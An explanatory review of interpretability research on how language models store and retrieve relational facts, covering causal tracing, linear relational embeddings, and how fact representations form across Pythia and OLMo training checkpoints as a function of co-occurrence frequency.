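# Early training checkpoints and relational knowledge in language models: what a model may store before it can answer

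## What does a checkpoint show that a finished model does not?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a language model's weights from one moment in its training. Researchers put the same questions to checkpoints from early, middle and late in training to see how a model learns to connect, for example, France with Paris. An early checkpoint has been trained on only a small part of the training text, and it gets some capitals right and others wrong. When it gets one wrong, the model may lack the fact, may favour the right answer too weakly, or may hold the fact in a form that the question did not bring out. The claim that models hold facts before they can answer questions about them needs evidence.

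A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm aims to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave Paris a probability of 0.05, the loss for that token is 3.0. At a probability of 0.62, it would be 0.48. Nobody enters the capital of France as a fact, so any link between the two names has to build up from many small adjustments as they appear in sentences about treaties, train strikes and football clubs.

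Researchers write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, here (France, capital, Paris). The relation "capital" is the set of all such pairs, France with Paris, Japan with Tokyo and so on. Inside a transformer, the type of network that these studies examine, each token has at each layer a hidden state, which is simply a long list of numbers. Leaving out some technical details, the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

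$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one token at a time. The last token's hidden state at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next word. A probe is any procedure that reads information out of hidden states, such as a small classifier that predicts a city from the hidden state over "France".

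### How a finished model gets from France to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements in three ways. First they ran it normally. Then they added random noise to the subject's tokens at the input, which cut the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. Restoring the state at layer 15, over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs (up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention), while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

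Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in the route between those two places. They studied GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, and their account has three steps. Applied to "The capital of France is", it runs like this:

1. Early and middle layers load the hidden state over "France" with things associated with France. When Geva and colleagues translated such hidden states back into words, "Iron Man" yielded Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers close to half of the 50 top-ranked tokens were words that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, and switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
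2. The relation, "capital of", reaches the final position, over the word "is". To locate this step they stopped the final position from attending to the words outside the subject, a few layers at a time. The answer's probability fell by 35% to 45%, and the damage came at earlier layers than the damage from blocking the subject, which reached 60%.
3. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, pull the object out of the subject's hidden state. For 68.2% of the questions to GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer already had the final answer as its top word. This is a real selection. Before it, the right object stood on average at about rank 1,000 in the subject's hidden state.

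For the first step, Meng and colleagues stress the middle layers, while Geva and colleagues also stress the early ones. The division of labour does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that in models built on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, the associations are stored more in attention. Meng and colleagues also rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer to insert false facts, such as a Space Needle in Paris, and took the success of the edits as evidence that they had located where facts are stored. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hase and colleagues (2023), whom Geva and colleagues cite, changed facts by editing layers other than the ones that such methods identify.

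The gap is bigger for early checkpoints, because Geva and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J). Their account covers only successful recall, but it suggests where to look when recall fails. The hidden state at "France" might never encode Paris, might encode it weakly, or might encode it while attention retrieves something else. All three failures could produce the same wrong word.

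### What the saved copies add

Checkpoints help researchers estimate how often a fact must appear in training before a model can use it. They can test the same fact, such as (France, capital, Paris), after it has appeared a few times and again after it has appeared many times, while the architecture and the source of the text stay the same. With a finished model, the only way is to compare different facts, such as the capitals of France and Burkina Faso, which differ in much more than frequency. "Ouagadougou" may take several tokens, and the training text contains less about Burkina Faso overall. Comparing checkpoints is still imperfect, because the model also learns many other things between them.

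In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used eight checkpoints of the open model OLMo, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They searched the training batches, as the model had received them, for about 10,000 subjects and objects. For each subject-object pair, they counted the training sequences up to a given step that contained both, which gave the pair's co-occurrence count. The search took about a day on 900 processors. An index of whole documents gives slightly higher counts, because training splits many documents into separate sequences, and "France" and "Paris" may end up in different ones.

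With such counts, a researcher can compare relations that became frequent early in training with ones that became frequent late. Merullo and colleagues did this for the linear relational embedding, a simple linear map from subjects to objects. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found that this map tended to form once a relation's subject-object pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average, regardless of when in training that happened. The counts only approximate how often the text states a fact, since a sequence about a train strike that mentions both France and Paris is also counted, but Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work that found the approximation quite accurate.

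Checkpoints also show when a pattern appeared during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do better on tasks whose key terms are common in the training text. Models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did, but only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training. Someone with only the finished models could find this correlation but would have no reason to suspect that it appeared so late.

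A checkpoint can also be the starting point for an experiment. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% of a run, and separately the last 21%, on text in which they had made most pronouns feminine, and the model scored lower on a test of gender bias. Changing the text while keeping all earlier training the same gives much better evidence of cause than a correlation across training does.

### Which models can be studied this way

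Work of this kind needs the intermediate weights, the training text and the order in which that text was used. Biderman and colleagues built Pythia because they found no existing set of models that offered all of these across a range of sizes. Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, every size was trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints. One is the untrained model, ten fall within the first 512 steps, where change is fastest, and the rest come every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. A script rebuilds the exact contents of any training batch.

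The other main source is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in the United States, with its OLMo models. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which came with more than 500 checkpoints and tools for inspecting the text that the model saw at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended this to models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters with thousands of checkpoints. The third generation has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement covers what the institute calls the entire "model flow", traceable back to the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion base model scores within a few points of strong conventional open-weight models on mathematics and code. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the newest family, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for people who want to study learning on modest hardware.

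In his slides on Olmo methods, Ai2 researcher Heineman (2026) distinguishes such "fully open" models from open-weight and closed ones. Open-weight models are released only as finished weights. Anyone can read their hidden states, but without the earlier checkpoints and the training text, nobody outside the company can tell when a model learned a fact or how often the fact appeared in training. Outsiders can reach closed models only through the company's interface, so they can ask questions but cannot read the hidden states. The direct evidence about early checkpoints therefore comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

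### Early studies: grammar first, facts later

The idea is older than these releases. In 2019, Saphra and Lopez followed a pre-transformer language model through training and found that it learned parts of speech before topics. A year later, Chiang and colleagues probed saved copies of ALBERT, a transformer, and found that scores on syntactic tasks rose faster than scores on world knowledge. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended that work with tests of grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning. It studied RoBERTa, which fills in a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. To get checkpoints, the researchers had to retrain the model from scratch, saving about 62 copies over a million steps, and they ran the same tests on every copy. On tasks such as labelling parts of speech, 97% of the total improvement came within the first 20% of training. On most tests of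 factual and commonsense knowledge, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and it hardly learned some facts at all, such as people's places and dates of birth.

In the same year, Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, trained a smaller RoBERTa on Wikipedia and tested it after one, three, five and seven passes through the text. Each time, they had the model fill in blanks, turned the completed sentences into triplets and joined these into a graph. On sentences about birthplaces, the number of edits needed to turn this graph into that of the fully trained public RoBERTa fell from about 141 to about 122. The smaller model's answers were moving steadily towards the public model's, but this doesn't establish that the answers were true. Even after seven passes, its graph was much further from the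 public RoBERTa's than was the graph of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, which was only 16.5 edits away.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed 290 checkpoints of BERT models from five different random initialisations. It found that the models acquired syntax at around 0.5% of training, and that later gains came mostly from knowledge about the world. On two of the nine tasks, however, probes scored above 60% on untrained models, probably because a classifier can memorise which label goes with which random but fixed list of numbers. A probe's score on a trained checkpoint therefore means little without subtracting the same probe's score on an untrained model.

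Later work has confirmed that models learn grammar early. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small models of a current design on 100 billion tokens. Scores on a standard grammar test reached about 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and then levelled off. They did not test whether the models had learned facts.

It is harder to say how far facts lag behind, because some tests are more demanding than others. In the grammar test used by Liu and colleagues, and later by Cheng and colleagues, the model sees two sentences and passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher score, so guessing gets half of them right. In Liu and colleagues' fact test, the right word had to outscore every other word in the vocabulary, so a checkpoint that ranked it second got the same zero as one that ranked it near the bottom. This difference may explain part of the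 delay. It can hardly explain all of it, since Liu and colleagues' commonsense tests also compared whole sentences, and models were slow to improve on those too.

### Three kinds of partial knowledge

Quite different states can produce that zero, and researchers call more than one of them "partial knowledge". Three imaginary checkpoints illustrate this, with invented probabilities for the word after "The capital of France is".

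One checkpoint assigns Tokyo a probability of 0.70 when the prompt is about Japan. For France, it assigns 0.04 to Paris, 0.03 to Lyon and 0.05 to London, with most of the rest on words like "the" and "a". These probabilities hardly change when Peru replaces France in the prompt. By this test, the checkpoint has learned some country-capital pairs, but not France and Paris.

Another checkpoint favours the right object too weakly to output it. It gives London a probability of 0.33, Paris 0.27 and Lyon 0.02. Replacing "France" with "Peru" in the prompt lowers Paris to 0.04, so "France" does raise the probability of Paris, but not enough to make it the top answer. If a little more training raises Paris to 0.34 and leaves London at 0.33, a test that counts only the top answer will make the fact look suddenly learned.

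In the last case, the checkpoint stores the fact but does not produce it for the prompt used. After "The capital of France is", it gives Paris 0.04, Lyon 0.03 and London 0.05, the same as the checkpoint that lacked the pair. When asked "Which city is the capital of France?", it gives Paris 0.58, London 0.12 and Lyon 0.05. A fact is answerable if the model gives it correctly in a specified question format, so this one is answerable as an open question but not as a sentence completion. The open question also shows that the fact is stored, meaning that a named test shows it to be present in the weights. The case would be harder if the checkpoint failed in every format while a probe still found Paris in the hidden state over "France", because the probe would then be the only evidence that the fact is stored.

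## How is a relation measured inside a model?

A trained classifier can memorise the answers, which is a problem when a probe is the only evidence that a checkpoint stores a fact. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by calculating a probe from the model's own computation, without training. For each relation they get one matrix and one offset, which turn the hidden state over "France" into an estimate of the hidden state from which the model would output "Paris". This is the linear relational embedding (LRE) that Merullo and colleagues later applied to OLMo checkpoints. Paccanaro and Hinton had proposed such embeddings in 2001 as a way to represent relations in a network, and Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training on text produces something similar.

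### From the model to a matrix

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let $s$ be the hidden state over the last token of "France" at some chosen layer, and let $o$ be the last-layer hidden state from which the model computes the next token. Everything that happens in between is a function $F$, which also depends on the rest of the prompt, the context $c$:

$$o = F(s, c)$$

$F$ runs through many layers of attention and MLPs, and it is not linear. Close to any one point, though, a smooth function is nearly straight. The slope of $F$ at a subject's hidden state $s_0$ is a matrix, the Jacobian $J$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ gives the rate at which the $j$-th number of $o$ changes as the $k$-th number of $s$ changes. The first-order Taylor approximation starts from the output for $s_0$ and adds the slope times the distance to the new subject:

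$$F(s, c) \approx F(s_0, c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \left[F(s_0, c) - Js_0\right]$$

An approximation built around France alone might be good only for France. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average over $n = 8$ example subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

This gives $o \approx Ws + b$ for any subject of the relation. The prompt used to compute the Jacobian for each of the eight subjects also contains the other seven with their answers, which makes the model more likely to continue with a capital than with some other plausible word. For most relations, the scores levelled off after about five examples.

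The averaging assumes that $F$ is a straight line plus an error, and that both the error and its slope average to zero across subjects. In practice, the average slope of the error is not zero, and it deviates in a consistent direction.

### A worked example with three countries

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the relation links a country to its continent. The subjects are France, Spain and Japan, and the objects are Europe and Asia. The model outputs Europe if the first number of $o$ is positive and Asia if it is negative. It ignores the second number.

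In this invented model, the first number of $o$ is four times the square root of the first number of $s$. If the first number of $s$ is negative, the model uses the square root of its absolute value and makes the result negative. The second number of $o$ is a tenth of the second number of $s$. France has $s = (4, 2)$, so its output is $(8, 0.2)$. Spain has $(1, 2)$ and gets $(4, 0.2)$. Japan has $(-1, 2)$ and gets $(-4, 0.8)$, because something else in its prompt adds 0.6 to the second number.

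Now estimate the LRE from France and Spain:

$$J_{\text{France}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad J_{\text{Spain}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The offset for France is $(8, 0.2) - (4, 0.2) = (4, 0)$, and for Spain it is $(4, 0.2) - (2, 0.2) = (2, 0)$, so $b = (3, 0)$. For Japan, the map predicts

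$$Ws + b = (-1.5, 0.2) + (3, 0) = (1.5, 0.2)$$

which decodes to Europe, while the model itself outputs Asia. To see what went wrong, write the same map in another way:

$$Ws + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i, c_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s - s_i)$$

The first term is the average output for the example subjects, so only the second term depends on the new subject. For Japan, the first numbers of the two terms are 6 and −4.5, so the European average outweighs the second term. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) call the first term the shared anchor in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They write that without some correction, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

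Hernandez and colleagues correct for this by multiplying $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

With $\beta = 3$, the first number for Japan becomes $-4.5 + 3 = -1.5$, and the map gives Asia.

| Subject | Hidden state $s$ | Model's output | Map with $\beta = 1$ | Map with $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (4, 2) | (8, 0.2), Europe | (9, 0.2), Europe | (21, 0.6), Europe |
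| Spain | (1, 2) | (4, 0.2), Europe | (4.5, 0.2), Europe | (7.5, 0.6), Europe |
| Japan | (−1, 2) | (−4, 0.8), Asia | (1.5, 0.2), Europe | (−1.5, 0.6), Asia |

$W$ is too small here because the curve is steepest around zero, between Spain and Japan, and neither example lies there. For real models, Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states, so the size of a change in $s$ does not carry through to $o$. They also found that the output changes from one subject to another by about 4.2 times as much as $W$ predicts for capitals, and 2.5 times as much for the sports that people play. They still use a single $\beta$ for each model, 2.25 for GPT-J.

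On GPT-J, the unscaled map ($\beta = 1$) matched the model's answer 43% of the time, averaged over relations. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same output for every subject, and it matched 17% of the time. The match rate rose to 59% at $\beta = 2.25$ and fell back to 52% at $\beta = 5$. So the anchor is a real problem, but the unscaled map did much better than a constant. Rohweder and colleagues, who worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B, use a slightly different formula. They scale the subject-dependent part of the offset along with $W$, and they choose $\beta$ separately for each relation.

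### Faithfulness

Let $D$ be the decoder, the last part of the model, which turns a final hidden state into a score for every token. Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token:

$$\arg\max_t D(\beta W s + b)_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s, c))_t$$

This formula measures whether the LRE gives the same answer as the model, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, an LRE that also gives Sydney counts as a success, and one that gives the correct answer, Canberra, counts as a failure. An early checkpoint could therefore have a highly faithful LRE for capitals while getting most capitals wrong.

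The comparison covers only the first token of the object, which can inflate the score. In the data of Hernandez and colleagues, 968 different fathers have only 400 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues found a more extreme case in OLMo-3-7B, where two relations about the years of US presidents initially scored a perfect 1.00 because the map and the model both produced just the space before the digits. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.79.

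### Causality

A map can match the model's answers without describing anything that the model uses. To test for this, Hernandez and colleagues run the map backwards. Say the aim is to make the model answer Asia for France. Let $o$ be the model's output state for France and $o'$ its output state for Japan. If the LRE is accurate, then $o' - o = \beta W(s' - s)$, and the change needed in France's hidden state is

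$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{\beta} W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

There are two difficulties with using this directly. $W$ stretches some directions a lot and others hardly at all, and its inverse does the reverse, so that small irrelevant differences in $o' - o$ become enormous. Hernandez and colleagues therefore break $W$ down by singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^T$, where the diagonal of $\Sigma$ lists how strongly $W$ stretches each direction. They keep only the $\rho$ largest of these values and invert those:

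$$W^{\dagger} = V_\rho \Sigma_\rho^{-1} U_\rho^T, \qquad \Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

This is a low-rank pseudoinverse. For capitals, they kept 68 values. They also left the factor $1/\beta$ out of the second formula because they found that larger edits worked better. They then replaced $s$ with $s + \Delta s$, let the model finish its computation, and counted a success if the intended object's first token ranked first. The causality score is the share of successes.

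In the example with three countries, $o' - o = (-4, 0.8) - (8, 0.2) = (-12, 0.6)$. The singular values of $W$ are 1.5 and 0.1. A full inverse would give $\Delta s = (-8, 6)$ and change the second number in France's state from 2 to 8, although that number is 2 for all three countries. Keeping only the larger singular value gives $\Delta s = (-8, 0)$. France's state becomes $(-4, 2)$, the model's output becomes $(-8, 0.2)$, and the answer is Asia.

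Dividing by $\beta = 3$, as the derivation requires, would have moved France's first number only to 1.33, leaving the answer as Europe. The edits to GPT-J were also larger than the scaled map implies. A high causality score is therefore good evidence that $W$ identifies directions in the hidden state that affect the answer, but weaker evidence that the map's magnitudes are correct.

Hernandez and colleagues compared their LRE edit with replacing one subject's whole hidden state with the other's, which should work about as well as any such edit can. For the relations they plotted, the two performed almost equally well at every layer. Two cruder edits, which wrote the answer's own representation over the subject, behaved differently, so the LRE edit is unlikely to work just by inserting the answer into the prompt.

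### Which relations come close to linear

The dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject-object pairs. Most are facts, and the rest concern common sense, word forms and social biases such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. The main results are for GPT-J, averaged over 24 random choices of the eight examples. This is a selection:

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
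|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and its comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country and largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person and sport played | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country and currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Landmark and country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company and headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Pokémon and its evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person and father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
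| Company and CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Of the 46 relations with reported scores, 22 reached a faithfulness of 0.60 or more. Some of these scores are more impressive than others because the number of possible answers varies. The gender associated with an occupation scored 0.98, but it has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Capitals scored 0.88 with 24 possible answers, which is much harder to reach by luck.

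The CEO relation is the most useful one for interpreting a low score. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies by the paper's count (a table in its appendix gives an average of about 90), yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached more than 6% faithfulness at any layer. GPT-J can answer these questions, so it must get from company to CEO in a way that a single linear map does not capture. Low faithfulness at an early checkpoint therefore cannot show that the facts are missing. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that there are too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly. The number of names can't be the whole explanation, since antonyms have 95 different objects and scored 0.69, far above the Pokémon.

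Causality averaged 0.81 and was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, partly because Hernandez and colleagues picked the layer and the rank $\rho$ for each relation to get the best causality. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations, which dropped to 0.74 when the researchers picked the settings for faithfulness instead.

The LRE beat three simpler maps in every category: one that decoded the subject's hidden state directly, one that added a fixed offset to it, and a regression trained on the same eight examples. The LRE did much worse when applied to the subject's input embedding, before the first layer, which fits the finding of Geva and colleagues that early layers add associated facts to the subject's state. It did about as well on hidden states from prompts containing only the subject, which suggests that it didn't rely on information from earlier words,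 such as "The capital of" in "The capital of France is".

Faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of layer. For the sport that a person plays, it held up until layer 17 of GPT-J and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers remove facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word, which in their prompt was "plays". When they cut the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport directly followed the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. A study that reads every checkpoint at the same layer could therefore mistake a shift between layers for a change in what the model knows.

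### What the matrix and the offset each contribute

An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that $W$ is not specific to "capital of". They tested OLMo-3-7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil. The model gave the correct capital and largest city for all 22, and the LRE for capitals got 12 capitals right. They then kept that LRE's offset but replaced its term $\beta W s$ with the one from the LRE for largest cities. This hybrid still produced 12 correct capitals, while the offset alone produced none.

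So the offset seems to determine which relation the answer belongs to, while the matrix supplies information about the country that applies to either relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and similarly found that the maps pick out broad properties that recur across relations. Word forms may work differently, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix does nearly as well on them without any offset.

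### Other models and other ways to fit the map

Hernandez and colleagues repeated their measurements on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Relations that scored high on GPT-J tended to score high on these models too, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.71 respectively. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers, almost the same as on GPT-J.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted the map by regression on three quarters of each relation's subject-object pairs, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They scored the map by how much closer it brought the subject's hidden state to the object's. Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 with faithfulness, so the ranking of relations does not depend much on whether the map comes from regression or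 from the Jacobian.

Jacobians also take a lot of computation. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that takes less, a linear probe trained to reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers. Unlike a Jacobian, this probe has to be trained, so it may learn something that isn't in the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether wording affects the measurement. Hernandez and colleagues asked for a capital in four ways, and faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. But Rohweder and colleagues cite *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* as showing that linearity varies with a relation's phrasing, and between models and layers.

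### Keeping only correct answers

Before evaluating an LRE, Hernandez and colleagues discarded every pair that the model got wrong. This removed about half of the dataset for GPT-J, but the share varied widely between relations. Eight of the 24 countries served as examples in each trial, and GPT-J gave the correct capital for all of the remaining 16. It correctly named the father of about 206 of 991 people.

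This rule assumes that a model that answers correctly has computed the relation. An LRE is supposed to approximate the computation that leads from France to its capital, which has presumably taken place if the model outputs "Paris". If it outputs "a" instead, the Jacobian may describe a quite different process, and the quality of the fit would be weak evidence about the relation. The definition of faithfulness does not itself require the rule, since the score compares the map with whatever the model outputs.

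The assumption is reasonable for a finished model, but it can fail in both directions. A model that answers "London" for France has at least produced a capital, and it may have used the same computation it uses for Japan, with a weaker signal from the subject. A correct answer can also come from a default response. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied, it began 54 answers with "University", which counts as correct whenever the true name starts with that word.

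The rule creates a further problem with early checkpoints, because the set of correct answers changes during training. An early checkpoint might give six capitals correctly and a later one sixteen, so a difference in faithfulness between them could come from the ten added countries rather than from a change in how the model handles the first six. The rule also removes the very facts that a model might store but be unable to give, and some studies of early checkpoints drop it.

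## Why measure relations on questions the model gets wrong?

Keeping only correct answers does little harm in a study of one finished model, but it does more harm when researchers compare checkpoints, because each checkpoint then gets its own test set. The table divides the 24 countries in the capitals data into three groups of eight by how often the training text mentions them. Its counts of correct answers are invented, on the assumption that a model learns common facts before rare ones.

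| Checkpoint | Most mentioned (of 8) | In between (of 8) | Least mentioned (of 8) | Total correct | Left for testing after 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Too few to compute an LRE |
| Middle | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Late | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 14 |

The early checkpoint has to be left out, because an LRE takes eight examples and the model has only six correct answers at that point. The other two checkpoints can be scored, but their scores cover different countries. Suppose that at both checkpoints the map works for 90% of the most mentioned countries, 70% of those in between and 50% of the least mentioned. Averaged over the correct answers, the middle checkpoint scores 0.80 and the late one 0.72. The relation seems to have become less linear, although nothing has changed for any country. Averaged over all 24 countries, both checkpoints score 0.70.

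The filter also discards a lot of data. Hernandez and colleagues lost about half of their factual pairs with GPT-J, a fully trained model. With an early checkpoint, the filter would probably keep far fewer pairs, mostly well-known facts.

### The same eight examples at every checkpoint

Merullo and colleagues dealt with this by choosing eight subject-object pairs for each relation and computing the LRE from those same pairs at every checkpoint, whether or not the checkpoint answered them correctly. If a checkpoint answers "London" for France, France is still one of the eight subjects, and its Jacobian describes how the model arrived at London. Each five-shot prompt gave the model five solved examples of the relation before the question, so even if a checkpoint can't name the capital of France, the examples strongly hint that the answer should be a capital.

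They made two smaller changes to the method. They chose the scaling constant $\beta$ separately for each relation, whereas Hernandez and colleagues used one per model. They also relied mainly on causality, because an early checkpoint that keeps giving the same word can score high on faithfulness. $\beta$ affects only faithfulness, so how they chose it doesn't change their main results.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether LREs work when computed from examples that the model, OLMo-7B, gets wrong. They computed LREs from sets of eight examples that the model got all right, half right or all wrong. Averaged across relations, neither causality nor faithfulness differed notably among the three conditions.

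That is encouraging, but the test provides the least evidence about the relations OLMo-7B knows best. For some of these, the model made too few mistakes to supply the wrong examples, so the averages leave them out. With 24 capitals, for instance, a model has to miss at least eight to make an all-wrong set possible.

Merullo and colleagues also don't state which checkpoint of OLMo-7B they used. If it was the finished model, many of its wrong answers were probably still the right kind of thing, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. An early checkpoint may answer "the" or "a", and a Jacobian computed around "the" could describe something quite different from how the model finds a capital. Repeating the comparison on the earliest checkpoint would show whether this matters.

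Examples with wrong answers of the right kind would plausibly do no harm. When Rohweder and colleagues replaced the matrix in the LRE for capitals with the one for largest cities, the LRE still produced capitals. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports that the maps for many relations share so much structure that they can be heavily compressed together with little loss of accuracy. If the matrix mostly captures broad properties of countries, it may matter little whether the eight answers used to compute it were true.

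### Frequency and the strength of the map

For the main study, Merullo and colleagues took 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. They dropped one, which asks for the continent of a landmark, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The remaining relations include countries and their currencies, and superheroes and their archenemies. They measured LREs in OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion training tokens, and after 1 and 2 trillion. They compared the scores with the co-occurrence counts up to each point. For GPT-J, they had only the finished model and counts from whole documents.

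Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together on average, compared with 0.66 for how often the subjects appeared on their own and 0.59 for the objects. So it seems to matter that France and Paris appear together, not just that both words are common.

Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality score is above 0.9. For each model, they looked for the co-occurrence count above which relations reach that score on average. Their table gives thresholds of 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B, but their abstract reverses the first two, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. A 2025 poster on the same work by Merullo, Smith and colleagues, *Linear structure of relations forms in LMs’ hidden representations*, reprints the table. The exact figures are more likely to be right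 than the rounded ones, so 2,000 is the safer number for OLMo-7B. In either version, the threshold for OLMo-1B, the smallest model, is at least twice that of the other two. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have lower thresholds, but they note that three models are too few to tell.

More surprisingly, the stage of training hardly seemed to matter. In the scatterplots for the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high causality scores at both early and late checkpoints. A very common relation could have a strong LRE after 41 billion tokens, while a rare one still lacked it after 2 trillion. This suggests that linear maps for common relations can form before a model becomes generally capable.

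A strong LRE is very likely above the threshold, but the outcome below it is less certain. Merullo and colleagues write in the abstract that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which allows for some below it. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that frequencies below the threshold will not yield LREs. The abstract's version is more trustworthy, because an average score of 0.9 above some count doesn't show how individual relations behave below it.

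### How early is the earliest checkpoint?

The first checkpoint in the study comes after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, which is still enough text for a lot of learning. If a relation's mentions are spread evenly over the training text, one that has reached 2,000 co-occurrences per pair by then will end up with about 100,000, so only very common relations can be above the threshold at that point. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times per pair in the whole text. That would be less than half a co-occurrence per pair by the first checkpoint, so many of the pairs had probably not appeared together at all.

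For the most common relations, the study may begin after the LRE has formed. If the LRE for countries and their largest cities was already strong at 41 billion tokens, the eight checkpoints cannot show when it formed or whether correct answers came before it. Pythia's checkpoints would suit these questions better because eleven of them fall within roughly the first billion tokens.

### Does frequency cause the map to form?

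Merullo and colleagues do not claim this. To test it, they would have to train a second model on text with some of the co-occurrences removed or added, which they say is expensive. Biderman and colleagues made this kind of change with pronouns, but only for the last part of a training run.

Without such an experiment, other differences between common and rare relations could explain part of the correlation. For example, a question about someone's father has far more possible answers than one about a country's capital, and countries appear in far more varied contexts than most people's fathers do. When Rohweder and colleagues tested their own method for predicting faithfulness, they controlled for how many subjects share each object and how common the answer's tokens are. They say frequency explains part of the variation between relations, which seems about right.

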